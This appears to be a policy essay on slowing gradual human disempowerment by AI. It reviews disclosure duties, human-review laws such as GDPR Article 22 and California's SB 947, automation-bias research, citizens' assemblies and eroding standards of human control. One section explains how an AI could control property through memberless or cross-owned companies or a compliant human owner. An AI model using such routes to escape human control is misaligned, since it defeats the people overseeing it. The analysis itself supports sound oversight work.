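The official figures show a slower decline. *Toxic Substances* (1994), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the fall in reported releases at 35 per cent between 1988 and 1992. Its figures imply a fall of at most 31 per cent by 1991, so the fall by 1990 was probably smaller still. The fall passed 40 per cent only later, and reached 46 per cent in 1995 according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1997), which runs the register. Meadows may have counted from the first reports, for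 1987, but EPA measured progress from 1988 because it considered that year's data the most accurate available.

Much of the early decline came only from changes in reporting. In 1989, EPA allowed plants to report ammonium sulphate as ammonia. That change alone removed about 400 million pounds from the total, over a quarter of the reduction reported between 1988 and 1991. Without it, the fall by 1991 would have been at most about 23 per cent.

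Plants could also change how they estimated their releases. In a sample from 1989 and 1990, 24 per cent had done so. A Virginia plant reported that its methanol releases had fallen from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year, but state officials found that only the estimating method had changed. More than half of Virginia's reported fall in air releases came from one factory that the state had forced to close.

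Some plants became cleaner. One installed new burners that cut its chlorine releases by 27 million pounds, and a company in Virginia eliminated 646,000 pounds of dichloromethane by switching to a non-toxic substance. But nobody could work out how much of the national decline came from changes like these. EPA wanted to ask companies how much waste they had prevented, but dropped the question because, GAO reports, the White House budget office objected to the burden on industry. Companies could also reduce releases by treating or recycling waste instead of producing less of it. EPA found that manufacturers generated 7 per cent more toxic waste in 1995 than in 1991, while their releases fell.

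Reporting thresholds distort the figures further. A plant generally has to report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000. If a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 one year, then uses 9,900 and releases 1,900 the next, its releases fall by 5 per cent, but the register shows them falling to zero. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) studied a similar register in Massachusetts and estimated that such gaps could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline. They could also put plants in the wrong quarter of the state's pollution ranking up to 45 per cent of the time, which matters if disclosure is supposed to work through shame.

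### Who acted on the register

James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when EPA first released the data. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Konar and Cohen report that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did.

Newspapers printed lists of the worst polluters. A consultant told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that five of his clients had been unhappy to be listed, and that only one of them would be on the next list. In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke regard this pressure on the worst performers as the register's great strength.

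Governments used the data too. GAO's *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (1991) found that federal and state agencies and campaign groups had relied on it to get laws passed limiting toxic emissions. In 1990, Congress also ordered EPA to set standards for 189 air pollutants, so companies had reason to expect limits even without pressure from local residents. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concludes that the register's most probable effect on companies' clean-up came through state and local governments' use of it, and that people had overrated the register itself. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which reviews a wider set of cases, finds that disclosure works best when a legal mechanism backs it.

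The register probably reduced pollution, but by less than Meadows thought, and the law contributed more than she thought. A campaigner who copied only the publication of data might achieve less than they hoped.

### The meter in the hall

In Meadows' story of the electricity meter in the front hall, the cycle is as short as possible because the person who reads the meter can also turn off the heater. She put the electricity saving at 30 per cent.

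Trials of feedback have found much smaller savings. Sarah Darby's review for Oxford University, *The Effectiveness of Feedback on Energy Consumption* (2006), put the usual saving from a meter or display at 5 to 15 per cent. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) combined 156 trials of different kinds of energy information and found an average saving of 7.4 per cent. The most rigorous studies, which had control groups and accounted for the weather and the type of household, found only about 2 per cent. Telling people how much money they could save tended to increase their energy use, perhaps because the sums were so small.

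In *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011), Hunt Allcott examined letters that compared about 600,000 American households' electricity use with their neighbours'. Households that received the letters used 2 per cent less than a randomly chosen group that did not. That saving is far short of 30 per cent but can still be worthwhile, since Allcott calculated that a price rise of 11 to 20 per cent would have had the same short-run effect. This favours Meadows' order in this case, because sending letters is much easier than passing a tax of that size.

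### Water reports, restaurant grades and calorie labels

Disclosure rules for drinking water are a better documented success. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year which contaminants they found and which standards they broke. Only larger suppliers have to mail the report to every customer, so researchers could compare them with smaller ones. *The impacts of the "right to know"* followed 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the larger suppliers reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent.

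Households can't switch to another water company, so managers were probably responding to complaints or the prospect of them. It also helped that the law already defined a violation and a regulator could punish it. Some of the improvement may not have meant cleaner water, however. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violations by taking extra water samples, which lowered the share of bad results.

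The restaurant grades in Los Angeles were long the standard example of successful disclosure. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Fung and colleagues relied on this research when they called the grades highly effective. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), and the result disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect.

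Calorie labels have a small effect. Petimar and colleagues (2019) studied 104 fast-food restaurants in the southern United States before and after they put calorie counts on their menus. Customers initially bought about 60 fewer calories per order, a 4 per cent drop, but calories per order then rose by 0.7 a week. After a year, the reduction was only about 23 calories. The labels were accurate and customers saw them when ordering, so a disclosure can follow nearly every rule of good design and still achieve little.

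### What AI laws make companies disclose

A disclosure duty can slow gradual disempowerment only if it tells someone how much influence people are losing. Few of the current duties do.

| Law | What it makes organisations disclose | Who can act on it | Does it report human influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, serious incidents | State officials, and the public for the published documents | No |
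| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incidents within 72 hours | State officials | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | A public summary of training data, and technical documents for regulators and business customers | Regulators, copyright holders, companies that build on the model | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools | Job applicants, city officials | Only that a tool helps to choose |
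| Illinois' employment law, since January 2026 | Notice that an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal | Workers, applicants, unions | Partly, but not how much the AI decides |

The first three concern the model and its developer. California's law, which also sets the compute threshold, covers catastrophic risk, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion. The AI Act's planned public database would reveal more about human influence, because public authorities will have to register the high-risk systems they use. A local newspaper could then find out that the welfare office uses AI, but not how often caseworkers disagree with it.

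Voluntary disclosure doesn't fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 facts they could publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had made the test harder and added companies, so developers may not have become that much more secretive. Developers disclosed especially little about how people use their models and what effects the models have, the information most relevant to human influence.

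New York City's audit law for hiring tools can fail at the first step because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, so an employer that believes its recruiters have the final say can publish nothing. Outsiders then get no disclosure in the cases where they most need to check whether people are still deciding. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices meant for applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the missing reports broke the law, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer has judged its tool correctly.

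### Counting jobs lost to AI

New York State was the first to ask employers directly whether automation contributed to job losses. Since March 2025, its mass-layoff notice form has included a box to tick if it did, and a further question about the technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had ticked the box.

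AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but employers were more willing to cite it elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. Telling investors that AI is replacing staff can make a company look efficient, while telling the labour department only invites questions. Neither figure measures AI's effect well, because the company chooses the explanation in both cases.

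Layoff notices also don't capture work that disappears without anyone being dismissed. If a translation agency stops hiring and lets its staff retire, it never files a notice. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would cover some of this by making large companies report the jobs they leave unfilled because of AI. The companies would still have to say why each job was empty.

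Asking for checkable facts would avoid the problem. The agency could report how many translators it employs and how many words it delivers each year. If the number of words doubles while the number of translators halves, a union could see what is happening without the agency's explanation. The union would still need evidence that the cause was AI and not work sent abroad, but it would know where to look for that evidence.

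### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Their measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest measures such as the share of popular content created by people and the complexity of new laws.

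AI's share of GDP, which seems the natural headline figure, could fall even as AI does more of the work, because the obvious way to calculate it is to count what people pay for AI, and AI is getting cheaper. In an invented example, a translation agency delivers 100 texts a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by people, at $100 each | 80 | 40 |
| Texts by AI | 20, at $20 each | 60, at $2 each |
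| AI's share of the texts | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| AI's share of the costs | 4.8 per cent | 2.9 per cent |

AI has taken over most of the work, and the economic measure has fallen. Counting texts works better, but only within one trade, because a count of translations can't be added to a count of benefit decisions.

The share of major decisions made by AI is closer to what matters, but it is hard to say who made a decision when a manager approved what a system recommended. A company that counts signatures will always attribute the decision to the manager. Kulveit and colleagues similarly ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

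One way to find out is to vary what the person sees or does and check whether the outcome changes. The welfare office could hide the system's recommendation on some claims, as it would to measure caseworkers' skills, and compare refusal rates with and without the recommendation. It could also publish how often an applicant's objection changes the result. If objections almost never succeed, either the decisions are excellent or nobody is considering the objections, and an outside panel could read a sample of files to determine which.

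The amount AI spends without supervision is easier to define, because a payment system can record whether a person approved each transaction. Banks could report the total to their regulators. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's part in lobbying. American lobbyists already file quarterly reports that journalists and rival groups read, so answers to an added question about AI would have readers from the start.

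AI laboratories have their own measures, such as estimates of how much of their code AI writes or how much of their research it leads. These could give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. They are flawed as measures of human influence because each company chooses its own tasks and scale, outsiders can't repeat the count, and the work of a few thousand engineers may be unlike anyone else's. High figures may also please investors, so publishing an automation index could reward the company with the highest one, whereas the toxic release register put pressure on companies to lower their numbers. The index would need a user whose interests differ from those of investors, such as a regulator that requires more safeguards as the figure rises.

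None of these measures can yet serve as a single national figure. The figures on appeals, spending and staffing are the best place to start because organisations already hold most of the data.

### Designing a disclosure duty

A group that wants a disclosure duty should settle these points before drafting it:

- **The user.** Name the people who will read the data and what they can do with it, such as appeal, strike, sue or refuse a budget. If nobody can act, work on that first.
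- **The fact.** Ask for numbers that an outsider can check, and avoid asking for motives.
- **The moment.** Put the information where the user decides. A letter refusing benefits should state whether AI recommended the refusal and how to appeal, because few applicants will look for an annual report.
- **The threshold.** Apply it to everything an organisation does with AI, so that splitting a system in two doesn't help, and inspect some organisations just below it.
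- **The starting value.** Collect a year of data before the duty begins. When a method changes, publish figures from the old and new methods side by side for at least a year.
- **The response.** Say what happens when a figure crosses a set level, for example that the office must hold a public review. Human oversight requirements can supply some of these responses.

A disclosure law should also fund checks on what is reported. EPA told GAO that it lacked the resources to find out why reported releases had changed, and neither EPA nor the states were required to verify the reported figures.

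The first sign of failure is that nobody uses the data. The group can check for use by looking for decisions that cite the data, such as a successful appeal or an amended contract. Website visits are a poor test, since a single reporter may achieve more than a thousand casual readers. If the group finds no such decisions after two years, it should ask users which step stopped them.

When offices game a reporting threshold, their figures cluster just below it. Suppose offices must report once they automate 1,000 decisions a month. If 40 offices have totals between 900 and 999 and only five have totals between 1,000 and 1,099, some are probably adjusting their numbers to avoid reporting.

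A missing baseline is harder to repair. EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) put toxic releases in 1988 at 4.57 billion pounds, but GAO later put them at over 4.8 billion. Measured against the first figure, the 3.2 billion pounds that companies reported for 1992 would be a fall of 30 per cent instead of 35. EPA at least had a figure from near the start, whereas a welfare office that starts counting only after it has delegated most of its claims could report a steady level of human influence every year, with no record of how much its caseworkers used to decide.

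## Rules, and who may change them

A rule can oblige someone to give decisions on benefit claims back to caseworkers, whereas a disclosure duty can only show that caseworkers no longer make them. Meadows put rules at level 5 because they determine what everyone in a system may do. To show how much depends on them, she imagined a university where students graded their teachers. The buildings and the people would be the same, but the people would behave very differently.

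The power to make rules is one level higher (level 4), because whoever has it can weaken or repeal a rule after the campaign for it has ended.

### Three laws that put a person in the decision

The European Union and California have the best-known laws that require human involvement in automated decisions.

| | EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California, SB 947 |
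|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Decisions made solely by automated means that seriously affect someone | High-risk systems, for example in recruitment or public benefits | Firing and disciplining employees |
| Human role | A person decides, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows automation | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | A person must corroborate the system's output if the employer mainly relies on it |
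| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | 1 July 2027 |
| Easiest way round | Someone signs off every decision | The overseer can override the system but never does | The reviewer rereads the data that the system used |

Article 22's weak point is the word "solely", since an employee clicking "approve" might seem to take a decision outside the ban. Courts have narrowed this gap. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

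The European Commission has tried to loosen the article. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the Commission's plan as a move away from the general ban. Under the plan, companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft by the member states left this change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the final text also needs the European Parliament's approval.

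Article 14 mostly binds the companies that build AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply a system so that its overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Being aware of a bias is much easier than resisting it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

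Article 14 would have applied to many systems from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing it took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards for complying.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence for a decision. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is weaker because the reviewer may use either other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or the data behind the system's output. If a warehouse system recommends firing a packer for her low scanning rate, a manager could corroborate this by looking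 up the same rate, and might never learn that her scanner was broken.

One strong feature of the law is that once officials show that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. This makes it risky for an employer to keep no records.

### How reviewers behave

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

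Later experiments support the first conclusion, at least in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20 per cent correctly, and even the most experienced managed only about 45 per cent.

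Job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

People don't always defer to algorithms, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about each family and could act on it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), found in three Dutch experiments that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil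 servants, but it took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the participants more careful.

Better systems may make review harder. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online essay, points out that people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. Errors also become rarer, and a reviewer who seldom finds one might well stop looking. If she read 40 files a day, a system that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would give her two errors a day to find, while one that was wrong 0.5 per cent of the time would give her one a week.

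Human review can also make decisions worse, which is an even harder problem for these mandates. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task and to hurt when AI was better. If AI keeps improving, catching errors will become a weaker reason to require human review. Supporters would then have to argue that a person should decide even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate, for instance because the public can hold that person responsible, or because the office would otherwise lose the ability to manage without the system.

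### Designs that do better

A popular remedy, showing reviewers an explanation of the AI's advice, can make them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it is right. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. An office that chooses software by staff satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

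Answering before seeing the AI's advice has a drawback too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who did this agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right.

Airport security scanners occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a bag, so managers can measure how many threats each screener finds. The welfare office could also test its staff by planting errors, which a supervisor would correct before any letter went out.

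It could also divide the work, so that caseworkers decide some claims alone and the system handles others. This would protect caseworkers' skills better than having them glance at every file. The division would fit badly with a law that requires a human check on every decision, unless the law also set a minimum share of claims for people to decide unaided.

Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then reject the plan. This matters because a reviewer usually starts after the agency has chosen the system, set the caseload and dismissed the staff who did the job before.

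### Keeping property out of AI's hands

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets. In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed related laws that prevent AI systems from being legal persons, which can own property and sign contracts in their own names. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

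These laws forbid something hardly anyone is attempting. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the Commission consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but more than 150 experts objected and the Commission didn't pursue it.

AI can control property without being a legal person, by controlling a company, which already is one. The law professor Shawn Bayern described one method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that obliges it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves it with no human members. Critics replied that the company wouldn't last, since the model law behind many states' statutes dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern had also suggested using two companies that own each other.

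A much simpler method is to keep a human owner who does what the system recommends. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. A ban on AI personhood would not have prevented this gift, because the chatbot's creator controlled the account.

An AI running a company would also inherit the company's political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Leggett points out that American corporations may fund political activity although they lack a human conscience. A law could aim at control instead of ownership, for example by requiring a named person to approve every payment above a certain sum and answer for it in court. But that person could approve whatever the system proposed. Personal liability might at least make them read each proposal first, but the rule would still depend on the same kind of human review that the mammogram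 and job-centre cases cast doubt on.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed SB 947, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

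TechRadar quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, because Congress has not turned it into law and no agency can fine a company that ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but the promise would have to be specific enough to prove broken, and the agency would have to be willing to pursue the case. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, Newsom used an expletive to dismiss the idea that the industry can regulate itself.

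From July 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing and security, and their record gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies using only what they had made public. The average score was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent, though a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public. OpenAI scored above 80 per cent overall, so voluntary rules can influence a company that wants to follow them, but they have the least effect on companies that don't.

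The accord also binds only AI developers and a chipmaker. Employers and public offices that replace people with AI have promised nothing.

### When breaking a rule pays

SB 947's civil penalty of $500 per violation lets us quantify Kulveit and colleagues' warning that costly limits invite evasion. A company that cares only about money would break the rule if a violation saved it more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

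| What skipping the human step saves per decision | Share of violations that officials must catch to deter it |
|---|---|
| $20, for a quick check of the file | 4 per cent |
| $60, for an hour's review | 12 per cent |
| $300, for a fresh investigation | 60 per cent |
| $600, for a panel hearing | Impossible at this fine |

The reviews that protect people best are therefore the hardest to enforce. Enforcement also gets harder as AI improves, because the saving grows while the fine stays the same. Courts can order more than the basic penalty, and most employers have other reasons to obey the law, so actual compliance should be higher than in the table.

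Criminal juries support the warning. The US constitution guarantees defendants a jury trial, which is an expensive way for humans to decide a case. Prosecutors and defendants avoid the expense by agreeing on guilty pleas, which doesn't require anyone to break or repeal the rule. In 2018, only 2 per cent of defendants in federal criminal cases went to trial, according to the Pew Research Center.

But the jury still matters in the cases that reach it, and defendants can insist on one. This suggests giving the people a rule protects the right to enforce it, because they notice violations that an inspector would miss. A fired worker knows whether anyone asked for her side of the story. An earlier draft of California's SB 947 let workers sue, but legislators removed that right in 2026, and the final law leaves enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors (CalMatters, *SB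 947*, 2026).

### Who writes the rules

The history of SB 947 shows how much power over the rules matters. California's legislature passed a stronger version in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it as "overly broad" and objected to making companies give notice of even the most innocuous tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, then promised to work with the governor's office on a new bill.

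According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and nearly every other employment decision. It would also have protected independent contractors and required employers to give notice before using a system. The 2026 law does none of this, so the governor's veto power changed the rule more than the votes of both legislative chambers did. Still, McNerney probably had little choice, and a narrow law may be easier to extend than a vetoed bill.

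The law also gives workers some power to make rules. A union can agree to waive the law if the contract does so explicitly and includes its own protection from management by algorithm. A strong union could use this to negotiate better rules than the state's, but a weak one might trade the law's protection for a pay rise.

AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to influence who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate AI laws in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, including some from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to funds of its own. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter AI rules. The money announced in support of lighter rules was about eight times that amount.

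Rich companies don't always get the laws they want. Large technology companies had wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban from a budget bill. The ban would have been a level 4 change because it would have taken away the states' power to pass such laws, rather than contesting each law on its merits. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which pursues a similar aim without Congress.

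Expertise is also a source of influence. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 decision-makers. One, a senator, said he couldn't consider all the important nuances of so many issues without help from interest groups. He checks their claims and asks them who disagrees, which is sensible but works only if the people who disagree have an organisation he can call. One senator's answers prove little about legislatures, but they suggest that a union or a patients' group could gain influence by supplying reliable information, which would cost much less than an election campaign.

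### Letting citizens decide

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Because the members don't need campaign donations, assemblies could reduce the influence of wealth on rules. Their success depends on what the government does with the recommendations.

| Process | What happened to the result |
|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004: 160 citizens propose a new voting system | 57.7 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had required 60 per cent |
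| Ireland, 2016–17: 99 citizens recommend ending the constitutional ban on abortion | Parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed |
| France, 2019–20: 150 citizens make 149 climate proposals | The president had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many; the members gave its response 3.3 out of 10 |
| Taiwan, 2024: about 450 citizens discuss fraudulent online advertising | Parliament passed a law within months that makes large platforms verify their advertisers |

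None of these groups could make law. Ireland's assembly succeeded because politicians wanted a way to settle a question they had avoided for decades, and because voters made the final decision. Sahoo's proposal would give assemblies much more power by making their decisions binding on regulators, so this record can't show how well it would work.

Taiwan found its participants in 2024 by texting 200,000 random phone numbers. It had already tried online consultation for a decade through vTaiwan, a project run by volunteers and officials. People vote on short statements and can add their own, but they can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for quarrels. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. The best-known consultation, in 2015, helped shape Taiwan's rules for Uber.

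Chris Horton reported in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about 80 per cent of which had led to some government action. "Some action" is a generous measure, and the government was free to ignore the results. The government also helped choose the topics, so the figure may be high mainly because it consulted people on questions where it was ready to act.

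For AI, the timing could matter more than the method. An assembly on automated benefit decisions would have the most effect if a law required the ministry to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, before signing a contract for the system. After signing, the ministry might have to cancel the contract at a cost and rehire staff to accept the recommendations.

### Signs that a rule is failing

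Full compliance on paper is weak evidence that people still decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that matched diagnoses to approved tests. A doctor signed every rejection, but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

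Review time is therefore a good first check, and most software already records it. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a low rate of successful objections, but deliberately planted errors can help to explain it. If reviewers override 1 per cent of real recommendations but catch 90 per cent of planted errors, the system is probably good. If they catch only 10 per cent of planted errors, they are rubber-stamping.

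Exemptions need a separate check, since each one can look reasonable when introduced. A 2021 US law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, which would have helped expose people holding assets on behalf of an AI system. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

Employers can also create exemptions without anyone's approval. Suppose a delivery company in California uses an automated system to help dismiss 1,000 people a year, of whom 600 are employees and 400 are contractors. SB 947 protects only the 600 employees. If the company moves half of its employees' jobs to contractors and dismissals shift in proportion, the law protects only 300 people the next year, and the company can still truthfully report that it complied in every case.

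## Standards of human control that slip

A rule can weaken without any new exemption if people come to expect less of it. In a 1991 newspaper column, Meadows wrote that American authorities had closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers about pollution at least 1,400 times the previous summer. States used different tests, and a national standard for closing beaches had been suggested. Meadows objected that people would once have been outraged by any sewage in the sea but now asked only for a consistent warning.

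Meadows called this "drift to low performance". People work on a problem when they see a gap between their goal and their present state. They can close the gap by performing better or by lowering the goal, which is usually easier. Peter Senge, a management scholar at MIT, called the same pattern "eroding goals" in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). If people come to demand less human control in this way, they could lose influence for decades while reviewers always find the system close to its target.

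### A lowered goal and a forgotten past

Suppose the welfare office requires its caseworkers to judge 90 per cent of sample claims correctly without AI. As they get less practice, their score falls to 80 per cent, so the manager makes 80 the target. The office then has less reason to train them, and the next scores are lower still. This reinforcing loop can run for a long time before anyone notices. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* describes a food company whose customers complained that a snack tasted worse. The snack had first fallen short of the company's quality standard more than ten years earlier, but managers were busy cutting costs and let the standard drift.

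Shifting baselines are a different mechanism, which the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced in 1995 to explain why his colleagues underestimated how far fish stocks had fallen. Each generation of scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal. He later wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation judges the world and society this way. In the welfare office, caseworkers hired after the change would think 80 per cent was what a good caseworker scores.

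An eroded goal can become a shifted baseline as soon as the experienced staff retire. The manager who lowered the target knew the old one and could have kept it, but the new caseworkers have never heard of it and need a record of it before they can defend it.

A difference between older and younger people's answers is not enough to show that a baseline has shifted. Older people who remember more birds may be right, or they may be idealising their youth. Jones and colleagues (2020) therefore asked hundreds of UK residents about ten bird species and compared the answers with historical data on those species. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020) reports that younger people were generally worse at recognising the changes in the data, but that knowledge and personal experience of nature helped to overcome the age gap.

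The pattern is common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people perceive environmental change. Older people had higher baselines in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction. But the review counted results regardless of size or statistical significance, and almost 80 per cent of the measures concerned people such as farmers and fishers. Studies that found no age gap may also have gone unpublished.

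Professionals may be less prone to letting their standards slip. Among 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England, experience made no significant difference to how common they thought six species were or should be. Perhaps this is because they can consult regular bird counts. Most people have no similar count of the decisions AI makes about them.

### A stable gap in a declining system

An illustrative calculation shows why an eroding goal is hard to detect. Let *I* be human influence and *S* the standard people expect, both starting at 100 points. Pressure to delegate lowers influence by 5 points a year, and people's efforts close the gap to the standard over two years:

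d*I*/d*t* = (*S* − *I*)/2 − 5

If the standard stays at 100, influence falls until the gap reaches 10 points. Effort then restores 5 points a year, which matches the pressure, and influence stops falling. Now suppose the standard drifts towards performance over eight years:

d*S*/d*t* = −(*S* − *I*)/8

Each year, effort now closes half the gap and the falling standard closes another eighth. Pressure widens the gap by 5 points a year, so the gap settles at 8 points, where these two effects together offset the pressure. Effort then restores only 4 of the 5 points of influence lost each year, so influence falls by 1 point a year, and the standard falls at the same rate.

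| Year | Fixed standard: influence | Fixed standard: gap | Drifting standard: standard | Drifting standard: influence | Drifting standard: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 90.1 | 9.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 8.0 |

An auditor who saw only the gaps would prefer the drifting system, because its gap is smaller and hardly changes after year 10. Since a stable gap is no evidence of a stable system, the auditor also has to see the levels.

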